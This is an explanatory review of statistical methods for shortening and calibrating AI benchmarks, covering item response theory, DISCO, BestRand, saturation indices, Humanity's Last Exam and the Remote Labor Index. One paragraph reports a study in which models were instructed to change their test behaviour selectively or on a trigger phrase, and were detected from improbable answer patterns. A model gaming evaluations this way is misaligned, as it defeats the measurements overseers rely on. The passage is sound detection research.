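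Hofmann and colleagues point out that the fitted model gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that no panel model solved, so an adaptive test can't rank these items. A new model that is better than the whole panel will soon reach them, and there is then no basis for choosing the next item or for judging which pass is most impressive. The only remedy is to refit the parameters with results from stronger models.

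### Keeping the items on which models disagree

Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, choose items without estimating difficulty or ability. They look at the probabilities that panel models assign to each answer option and keep the items on which the models differ most. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

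H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. The second term removes uncertainty that the models share. If every model assigns probability ½ to each of the same two options, both terms are 1 bit and the divergence is zero.

When every model is certain of its answer, the second term is zero and only the spread of answers counts. The table shows this for three models.

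| Answers | Correct answer | Divergence | Pairs separated by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A | 0 bits | 0 |
| A, A, B | A | 0.92 bits | 2 |
| A, B, C | A | 1.58 bits | 2 |
| A, B, C | D | 1.58 bits | 0 |

In the last row, the divergence is as high as it can be for three models, but all three are wrong, so the item doesn't change the differences between their scores. The measure doesn't use the correct answer, so it can rank such an item above one that separates two pairs of models.

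Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the item with the highest divergence provides the most information about a model's score. The proof assumes that no two models in the panel have the same score, so identifying the model that gave an answer also identifies its score. Any clue to the model's identity therefore counts as information, even a habit unrelated to ability. The proof also considers one item at a time, so two items that divide the panel in the same way can both rank highly, although the second adds little.

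DISCO can use an item that every model fails because it estimates scores from models' answer probabilities. It combines a model's probabilities on all the selected items into a "signature". A random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, has learned from the panel how signatures relate to full-benchmark scores. If models that wrongly choose B tend to score higher overall than those that wrongly choose C, the forest can use that difference, which a count of correct answers would miss.

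Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. They built the panel from models published before 13 January 2024 and used 100 questions to predict the scores of about 40 newer models. The version below uses a related measure, the predictive diversity score. It takes the highest probability that any panel model assigns to each option, then averages these values. When all the models are certain, the score is proportional to the number of different answers they give.

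| Items | Prediction | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Share passed | 3.45 points | 0.916 |
| 100 random | Random forest | 1.81 points | 0.933 |
| 100 with the most disagreement | Random forest | 1.07 points | 0.987 |

The random forest produced most of the reduction in error, cutting it by 1.64 points before the researchers changed the items. Most of the improvement in ranking came from item selection, which was therefore more valuable for someone who only wants to know which model is better.

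The method needs a large panel. With 382 panel models the rank correlation was 0.987, but it fell to 0.844 with 30 and to 0.652 with three. Marking models right or wrong on 100 random questions ranked them better than the method did with either of the smaller panels. The method also worked less well when the models being tested were much stronger than the panel. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the weaker half of their models as the panel and tested the strongest 30%, the correlation was 0.892, compared with 0.874 for random questions scored directly. The random-question correlation varied between runs by several times that difference.

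Running the panel took 3,284 hours on a graphics chip, compared with about 8.5 hours to test one model on all of MMLU. Unless the panel's results already exist, DISCO therefore saves computing time only after 389 evaluations. Developers who test every checkpoint can reach that number in a single training run. DISCO also needs probabilities for a fixed set of options, so it can't be used for essays or with many commercial models.

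When only pass/fail results are available, researchers can replace the divergence with the entropy of the pass rate. This entropy is highest when half the panel passes, and it ranks items in the same order as the number of pairs each item separates. An item that every model fails scores zero, even if the models give different wrong answers.

### Fixed subsets chosen by information

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested that simplified version of DISCO and methods based on Fisher information on safety benchmarks, where a pass means a safe response. Two of the methods give every model the same items. The first adds up each item's information over all the panel models and takes the items with the highest totals. The second adds one item at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard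 errors.

The invented example below shows how they can differ. A designer has to choose two of three items for a panel of one weak and one strong model.

| | Information about the weak model | Information about the strong model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Item 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Item 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Choosing by total information selects items 1 and 2, which reveal almost nothing about the strong model. The standard errors are 0.73 for the weak model and 2.24 for the strong one. The second method, marginal information, also starts with item 1 but then selects item 3, because the strong model is still poorly measured. The standard errors are then 0.95 for the weak model and 1.05 for the strong one.

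Spagliardi and colleagues first discarded items whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less across the models. In practice this removes only items that every model passed or every model failed, because even in their largest panel, which had 82 models, one differing result gives a variance of 0.012. ATLAS has a stricter filter, which removes items with a pass rate above 95% or a correlation below 0.1 with the total score. These rules are probably why its HellaSwag bank contains about 5,600 items, little more than half of the original benchmark.

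The researchers then repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and compared how the ten ranked on the short test and on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations. For the first five benchmarks, it uses the smallest number of items tested at which the adaptive method reached a correlation of 0.90, so the comparison slightly favours that method.

| Benchmark | Full size | Items used | Adaptive | Marginal information | Total information | Random |
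|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Among ten models, a correlation of about 0.90 results when one model is ranked three or four places from its true position and each model it passes shifts by one. That is good enough to order the models roughly, but not to decide which of two neighbouring models is better.

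Selecting items by marginal information worked nearly as well as adaptive testing on most benchmarks, and it allowed every model to be given the same test. Selecting by total information did worse than random choice on Anthropic Red Team and HarmBench, as might be expected, since it does not account for what the other selected items already measure.

On SafetyBench, random choice reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 with more than 3,000. One plausible cause is the small panel. Ten of the 29 models were set aside, leaving only 19 to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items. With so few models, some items will look highly discriminating by luck, and a search for the most informative items picks those first. But the panel's size can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive testing did somewhat better than random choice on WMDP, where the panel was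 just as small.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck inflates the estimated discrimination of selected items. They split their panel of models in two and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers assumed that extreme values are unlikely.

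The study covers eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. The researchers began with 5,255 items and removed 188 (3.6%) because models hadn't answered them or every model had the same result.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the eight benchmarks measure at least two distinct abilities and probably three: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. They built a fixed test of 25 items for each and tried these tests on models they had left out of the calibration.

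| Test of 25 items | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Adaptive tests of about ten items estimated scores on three of the individual benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the error was 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score on all eight, an adaptive test of 25 items was as accurate as about 55 random items. The fixed test beat random selection only up to about 50 items.

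HarmBench was one of the three benchmarks where ten adaptive items did better, although Spagliardi and colleagues had found no advantage there over random choice. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different panels, different selections of HarmBench items and different measures of success. One measured the error in the estimated score, and the other measured the ranking of ten models.

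One of the eight benchmarks in the combined score, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that refuse a lot do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the two cancels part of the difference between strict and lenient models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that a higher score meant more refusals on all the refusal benchmarks. With 25 random items, the rank correlation with the full combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any method of selecting items gave. The reversed score measures strictness, though, so someone who wants a model that is both safe and helpful would have to report the two separately.

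The fitted parameters also helped the researchers detect models that deliberately changed their behaviour during a test. They instructed models to be extra cautious on only one type of harmful request, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, then looked for improbable patterns such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, they caught 90% of the models that were cautious on one type of request and 97% of those that responded to a trigger phrase. They caught only 35% of the models that were extra cautious on every item, because the results resembled those of a model that is always strict. An adaptive test would probably weaken this check, because it mostly gives items that a model has about an even chance of passing, and neither result on such an item is surprising.

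## Does careful selection beat a random sample?

The answer depends on whether evaluators want the shorter test to rank systems or to estimate their scores on the full benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. Most of the methods it reviews try to recover the full benchmark's result, while a few keep only difficult or discriminating items and score systems on those directly.

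In the invented example below, a panel of systems that includes A and B has attempted a large benchmark. The panel systems all pass the same half of the items, all fail another 30%, and have mixed results on the remaining 20%. C is a newer system outside the panel.

| | Share of benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the whole panel passes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed items | 20% | 75% | 50% | 70% |
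| Items nobody in the panel passes | 30% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Full score | | 65% | 60% | 74% |
| Full score estimated from mixed items | | 65% | 60% | 64% |

On the mixed items alone, A scores 75% and B scores 50%. The order is the same as on the full benchmark, and the gap is five times as large. These scores aren't enough to work out the full-benchmark scores, but anyone who also knows the panel's results can do so by adding 50 percentage points to a fifth of each system's score on the mixed items. With this formula, 50 mixed items estimate A's full score with a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 6.7 points for 50 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Selection is therefore better for both comparing systems and estimating their full scores, as long as new systems behave like the panel.

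The formula underestimates C because C passes a third of the items that nobody in the panel could pass. C has the highest full score, but the formula gives it 64%, which is ten points too low and puts it behind A. Testing C on more of the mixed items wouldn't correct this, because the missing points come from items outside the test. With 50 random items, C's standard error would be 6.2 points, and a larger sample would reduce it.

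### Random samples with a regression

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a language model's full score from 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the first experiment, they picked three quarters of the models at random as the panel and tested the methods on the rest.

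The simplest method reports the share of a random sample that the model passes. Another keeps the random sample but fits a regression that predicts the panel models' full scores from their results on those 50 items. If the sample has too many easy items, the panel models also score higher on it than on the full benchmark, and the regression can correct for that.

Two of the other methods choose items by clustering. Anchor Points groups items on which the panel models behave alike, tests one item from each group and weights it by the group's size. GP-IRT, a version of tinyBenchmarks, combines this kind of weighted score with predictions from an item response model. The table gives average errors in percentage points for six of the 11 methods. The last column comes from a second experiment with stronger models.

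| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, share passed | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Random sample, corrected (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, adding the regression cut the error of random sampling by an average of 37%. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%, and GP-IRT reduced the error by 30%. So, as with DISCO, most of the gain came from using the panel's results to predict the score rather than from the choice of items.

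By the square-root rule, cutting the error by 37% is equivalent to using about two and a half times as many items. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, which is worse than the two best methods achieved with 50. With 200 random items the error was 2.1, about level with the best method's 2.0 at 100. These averages don't support their claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models.

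### Models stronger than the panel

The second experiment used the weakest half of the models as the panel and estimated the scores of the strongest 30%. This is closer to how developers use benchmarks, since they usually hope a new model is better than the old ones. Plain random sampling did about as well as before because it doesn't use the panel, but the regression's error rose to 13.6 points, almost three times that of random sampling.

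Using more items hardly helped. With 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 for random sampling. As with system C, the problem was what the method had learned from weaker models, which a longer test couldn't fix.

Only one method, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), did better than plain random sampling on average, and it won on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the share of a random sample that the model passes and corrects for how easy the sample was. To do this, it fits a separate regression for each new model that predicts the model's result on any item from the panel's results on that item. If the benchmark has N items and the model attempts n of them, the estimate is

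share passed + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

Suppose a model passes 60% of a small sample from a large benchmark. The regression predicts an average of 62% on the tested items and 57% on the untested ones, so the sample was apparently about five points too easy, and the estimate falls to 55%. If the panel's results don't help predict the new model's, the two predictions should be nearly equal and the estimate stays close to 60%. This avoids the large errors of the ordinary regression, but it also limits the gain. With 50 items, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. With 200 items, the reductions were 12% and 2%.

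Another way to avoid relying on past results is to choose items by their content. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, had a language model rate each question on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it requires, then picked a varied set. Using 0.25% of the questions behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, they predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 points.

### Why random samples sometimes go badly wrong

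Language models tend to fail the same items. A random sample that happens to be easy therefore raises nearly every model's score at once, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the standard deviation of this shared error:

s = cσ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

Here k is the number of items drawn from N, M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of 1,000 items, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. With many models, the part of the error they share has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so about one draw in twenty shifts the average score by more than 5.9 points. If the models' failures were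 unrelated, the shared part would shrink towards zero as M grew.

Most draws are much better than that, which is why random sampling does well on average. But developers usually fix one subset and reuse it for every later model, so, as *HoloCosm* (2026) points out, the quality of that particular draw matters. Ling, Zhong and colleagues designed a method called BestRand to avoid the bad draws:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the intended test, and run five "probe" models on it.
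2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the intended size from the pool, and calculate each probe's score on each subset.
4. Keep the subset on which the probes' scores are closest to their pool averages, and test every other model on it.

The table gives the average error in percentage points when the test keeps 10% of the items. Multimodal benchmarks combine text with images or other media, and agent benchmarks consist of tasks that take many steps.

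| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor Points | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |
| BestRand | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |

BestRand had the lowest error in all three groups, but its advantage over random sampling is modest. On the text benchmarks, a plain random sample would need about 13.5% of the items to match the average error BestRand reaches with 10%. Running five probes on 40% of the items takes as much computing as two full evaluations. If the probes take as much computing to run as the models being tested, BestRand saves computing time only after more than 50 further models. It makes more sense when the probes' results already exist, or when one bad draw would have serious consequences.

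The comparison also puts tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points at a disadvantage, because each method had results from only five models to use in choosing items, whereas the original tinyBenchmarks used more than 300. When Ling, Zhong and colleagues supplied results from hundreds or thousands of models, the strongest alternatives were about as accurate as BestRand. Clustering items by past results is therefore a poor choice when those results come from very few models, but the table isn't evidence that it fails with many.

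A separate test used older models to choose the items and newer ones to measure the error. Random sampling had an average error of 2.01 points, tinyBenchmarks 2.27 and BestRand 1.73. BestRand probably stays accurate on newer models because it uses the probes only to reject unrepresentative samples. Its score is still the share of items passed, with no prediction based on older models.

### Choosing tasks for computer-use agents

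Small panels are common when each evaluation is expensive. Running GPT-5.4 on one long set of computer tasks costs about $4,000, according to Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) in *CUA-Speedrun*. They looked for smaller versions of several benchmarks, including OSWorld, which tests AI agents on desktop computer tasks. They had results for nine agents on 295 tasks. For each agent, they used the other eight agents' results to choose 32 tasks, then compared the agent's estimated score with its score on all 295.

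| Way of choosing 32 tasks | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random | 5.95 points |
| Random, balanced by difficulty | 5.08 points |
| Inspired by item response theory | 8.08 points |
| Energy-based | 4.42 points |

The energy-based method looks for a set of tasks in which the patterns of agents' results occur about as often as in the full benchmark. The method inspired by item response theory fits a one-parameter model and predicts each agent's full score from its estimated ability. This second method did worse than random choice, but it had very little data to fit with eight agents, so the result is weak evidence about how item response theory would perform with many agents.

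The energy-based method's lead over balanced random sampling is also uncertain. Without rounding off partial credit, its error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50 and 4.21 with 51, so changing the set by one task can roughly halve or double the error. Aggarwal and colleagues also chose this method after several rounds of the same kind of test, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is. Their rule for preserving the ranking of agents kept only 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks, but it kept 52 of the 63 in OSWorld's successor, so it shortened that benchmark much less.

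### Why studies of ranking are kinder to selection

The results so far concern errors in the estimated score, but a test can estimate scores poorly and still rank models well, because an error that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found that with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had a larger score error than random sampling but could reliably rank models that were closer together in score.

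They measured how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items from MMLU, the required gap was 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. With ten items from BIG-Bench Hard, it was 6 points for Anchor Points and almost 15 for the other methods. These methods used results from 300 models, far more than in the BestRand or OSWorld comparisons.

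At about 250 items, random sampling had caught up with careful selection on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and every method could rank models two points apart. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Nearly half of its groups then contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half the benchmark, so a few tested items represented thousands of others.

Careful selection helps most on very short tests, but these can't reliably separate similar models however the items are chosen. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 items. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Anchor Points, built from the results of 33 models, ranked 33 others slightly better than methods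 that ignore past results when the test was extremely short, and no better otherwise.

Fluid Benchmarking's ranking advantage also shrank on longer tests, but the method makes training curves smoother, a benefit that studies of score error don't measure.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

Selection can also help when evaluators choose a few whole datasets from a large collection, because a random handful may miss important kinds of task. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, chose datasets by their measurable features, without using models' past results. On 112 datasets for classifying time series, several methods preserved the full ranking better than random choice. The best method gave a rank correlation of 0.95 with five datasets. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, the gain was small and usually not statistically significant.

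The most statistically informative choice isn't necessarily the best. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, imagines a collection with three nearly identical chemistry tests and one unrelated test. A rule that maximises entropy soon picks the unrelated test because the other results can't predict its result, but its result can't predict theirs either. Smola instead recommends choosing benchmarks so that each one left out has a close substitute among those chosen. On 11 collections of published scores, this rule predicted the missing scores significantly better than random choice in roughly half to two thirds of the comparisons, and never significantly worse.

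## How hard should a new AI benchmark be?

Researchers who shorten an existing benchmark can see from past results how hard each item is, but the designer of a new one has to choose a difficulty partly for systems that don't exist yet. Very hard items leave plenty of headroom (the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable one), but few systems pass any of them at launch. Moderately difficult items separate current systems well, but the next generation may pass nearly all of them.

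The table uses the two-parameter model to show the rough size of this trade-off for three invented benchmarks, whose items all have open answers and a discrimination of 1. It lists how many items each benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting a half-unit difference in ability between two leading systems, with the systems' approximate score in brackets.

| Ability of the leading systems | All items at difficulty 0 | All items at difficulty 3 | Half of each |
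|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at launch) | 250 (50%) | 1,400 (5%) | 430 (27%) |
| 1.5 | 420 (82%) | 420 (18%) | 420 (50%) |
| 3 | 1,400 (95%) | 250 (50%) | 430 (73%) |
| 4.5 | 5,800 (99%) | 420 (82%) | 780 (90%) |

At launch, the hard benchmark needs more than five times as many items as the medium one. After the leading systems have gained three units of ability, the medium one needs more than five times as many as the hard one. The mixed benchmark is never the best of the three, but it works acceptably well throughout.

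### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out which ones stop separating the best language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level that seems attainable. They call it stagnated if the scores are close together but well below that level. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model appears.

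Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error to get R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{ [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / m }

The index is exp(−R²). It is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low between 0.01 and 0.3, high from 0.7, and very high from 0.9.

In an ordinary standard error, m would be the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and they didn't want size to dominate the results. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%:

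| Items in the benchmark | Index with the square root | Index with the full number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | Below 0.01 |

By default, the index uses an item count of about 32 for a 1,000-item benchmark, which gives very high saturation. Using all 1,000 items gives low saturation. If the top score is 92%, a spread of about 2.6 points below it would be significant in an ordinary unpaired test, but the default index stays in the high class until the spread reaches about 4.6 points.

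Using the full number has the opposite fault, because it can make the benchmark seem to separate models that don't differ. If five equally good models took separate tests of the same length, luck alone would spread their scores over about 1.6 standard errors on average, which gives an index of 0.07.

With the saturation index's default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding what share of them is saturated.

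The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its ceiling is the best score so far. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose designers replace questions regularly, the top scores were around 79% and the index was 0.99. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of task and found that the saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, but models had levelled off well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. Majumdar suggests that good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which the model has no information about. If so, harder writing tasks wouldn't restore the separation between models.

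### What the saturated benchmarks have in common

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that considered several properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects, and older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, as the table above shows, because the larger of two benchmarks with the same top scores gets a lower index.

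Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that kept separating models for years. This suggests that expert authorship helps, but the crowdsourced benchmarks in the study were older on average, and experts may have written harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper but didn't include it in their regression, so the study doesn't establish whether benchmarks that start out harder take longer to saturate.

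The study found no benefit from keeping the test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, an exact test comparing the saturated share of private and public benchmarks would not have reached significance, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit. The study also found no difference between multiple-choice and open-answer benchmarks, and those groups (28 and 31) were large enough for a big difference to show.

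### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Its designers made it hard by testing questions on language models, a process described by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*:

1. A contributor submits a question, and several leading models try to answer it.
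2. A short-answer question goes forward if the models fail. A multiple-choice question goes forward if they do worse on average than random guessing.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggest improvements.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approve the final questions and keep some of them private.

More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that were too hard for the models. Prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 helped attract experts.

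This screening keeps items that do not separate the screening models from one another, and it can also bias comparisons between those models and others. The screening models still scored above zero on *Humanity's Last Exam*, because a model that fails a question once may pass it the next time. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) left such questions in and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They reported a best score of 8% on the full set but thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

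The table below shows the leading scores over time. The later rows come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a comparison by R&D World (2026) and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. Two models count as separated if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Date | Leading scores | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8.0%, 4.6%, 4.1%, 2.7% | The first from the rest |
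| April 2025, text questions only | 18.6%, 14.0%, 11.1%, 8.6%, 8.6% | The first three, but the next seven tie |
| June 2026, no tools | 59.0%, 56.8%, 49.8%, 41.4% | All except the first two |
| Autumn 2026 | 54.8%, 46.5%, 46.4%, 46.1%, 44.5% | The first, but the next five tie |

(The last two rows cover different models and come from different evaluators, so the fall from 59.0% to 54.8% isn't a decline.)

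HLE separated the best models even when all of them scored below 20%, because it has 2,500 questions. At a score of 8%, the margin of error is only about one point either way. A large benchmark can therefore start out very hard and still rank the leaders if they differ enough. The autumn 2026 scores are close to the most informative level, yet five models are within 2.2 points of one another. These models are hard to separate because their abilities are similar, not because of how difficult the questions are.

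Scale Labs' rule is also stricter than necessary. The difference between two scores can be significant even when their intervals overlap slightly, and a paired test, which compares the models question by question, would be more precise. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models scoring around 45% differ on about a quarter of the questions, so a paired test could detect a gap of about two points and might just distinguish the second model from the sixth.

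The same leaderboard shows another weakness of the saturation index. The index uses only the first and fifth scores, so one exceptional model can lower it even when the others are tied. The top five models give a moderate value of 0.34, but without the leader, the next five give 0.95, which is very high saturation.

Tools such as web search raise scores and can also narrow the gaps between them. In a comparison by the software company Vellum, three Claude models scored 60.9%, 57.8% and 56.6% on HLE without tools, and 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% with them. With 2,500 questions, a gap must be about 2.7 points to be significant in an unpaired test, so the first model's lead is significant only without tools. The best score with tools then rose to 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

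### A ceiling below 100%

The remaining headroom on HLE is probably smaller than 26 points, because some of the reference answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had incorrect or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). These subjects make up about 18% of the exam, so if a perfect system lost a point on every such question, these errors alone would limit its score to about 95%. The real ceiling also depends on how many answers are wrong in the other subjects, which this figure doesn't cover.

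Screening benchmark questions for difficulty makes wrong reference answers more likely to survive. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes the screen. As models improve, they solve the sound questions first, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of the questions they still fail.

The Center for AI Safety has released HLE-Rolling, a version of Humanity's Last Exam that it keeps correcting. In September 2026 it also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. Scale Labs says the aim is to give researchers something to move to when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

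The Center and Scale AI also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates language models, published HLE-Diamond scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. An unpaired comparison on 1,000 questions needs a gap of about 4.2 points to separate the first two models, slightly more than the 4 points between them. With 2,500 questions, a gap of 2.6 points would be enough. Better questions may justify the smaller set, but only if they make up for the lost precision.

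### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gets its difficulty from using real, paid freelance projects as its tasks. It measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

The best agent completed six projects in every 240. An exact paired test needs at least six wins, all for the same agent, to show a significant difference. At that rate, a test on fewer than 240 projects could not have separated the best agent even from one that completed nothing. The score was useful evidence that agents could do little of this work, but it was a poor basis for ranking them.

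In Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%. About 40 projects would be enough to make a 20-point gap significant in an unpaired test. The index now clearly separates the leader from the other two models, but it does not clearly separate those two from each other.

A demanding pass standard, like very hard tasks, can leave models tied because they all fail. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A pass-or-fail score on that standard gives all six the same result, even if some did better work than others.

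The Remote Labor Index also shows how fast a benchmark of medium difficulty can become obsolete. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. The same increase would have taken a system that started at 50% to about 96%. On HLE the odds rose about 33-fold in less than two years, though part of that increase came from allowing tools.

### Harder but smaller

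In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index, which combines results from several benchmarks. It replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond and removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its own test of knowledge. It also reduced CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, to a hard subset of 40 by removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

On the hard subset, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models always passed the 30 removed questions, they would score 84% and 78% on all 70. The gap shrinks from 11 points to about six, but it equals 4.4 questions either way. Removing the easy questions made the gap look larger and saved computing time without changing the evidence about which model is better. Some of the removed questions may still have been informative for weaker models.

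At a score of 50%, a single run on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies five runs per question. If the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, as in Miller's example, five runs reduce the standard error to about 5.4 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 4.6.

CritPt makes up 10% of the combined index, so an error of 5.4 points on it moves the total by about half a point. When the new index appeared, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. The random selection of physics questions therefore adds substantial uncertainty to a lead that small. HLE-Diamond has the same weight, but its standard error is only about 1.6 points because it has 1,000 questions.

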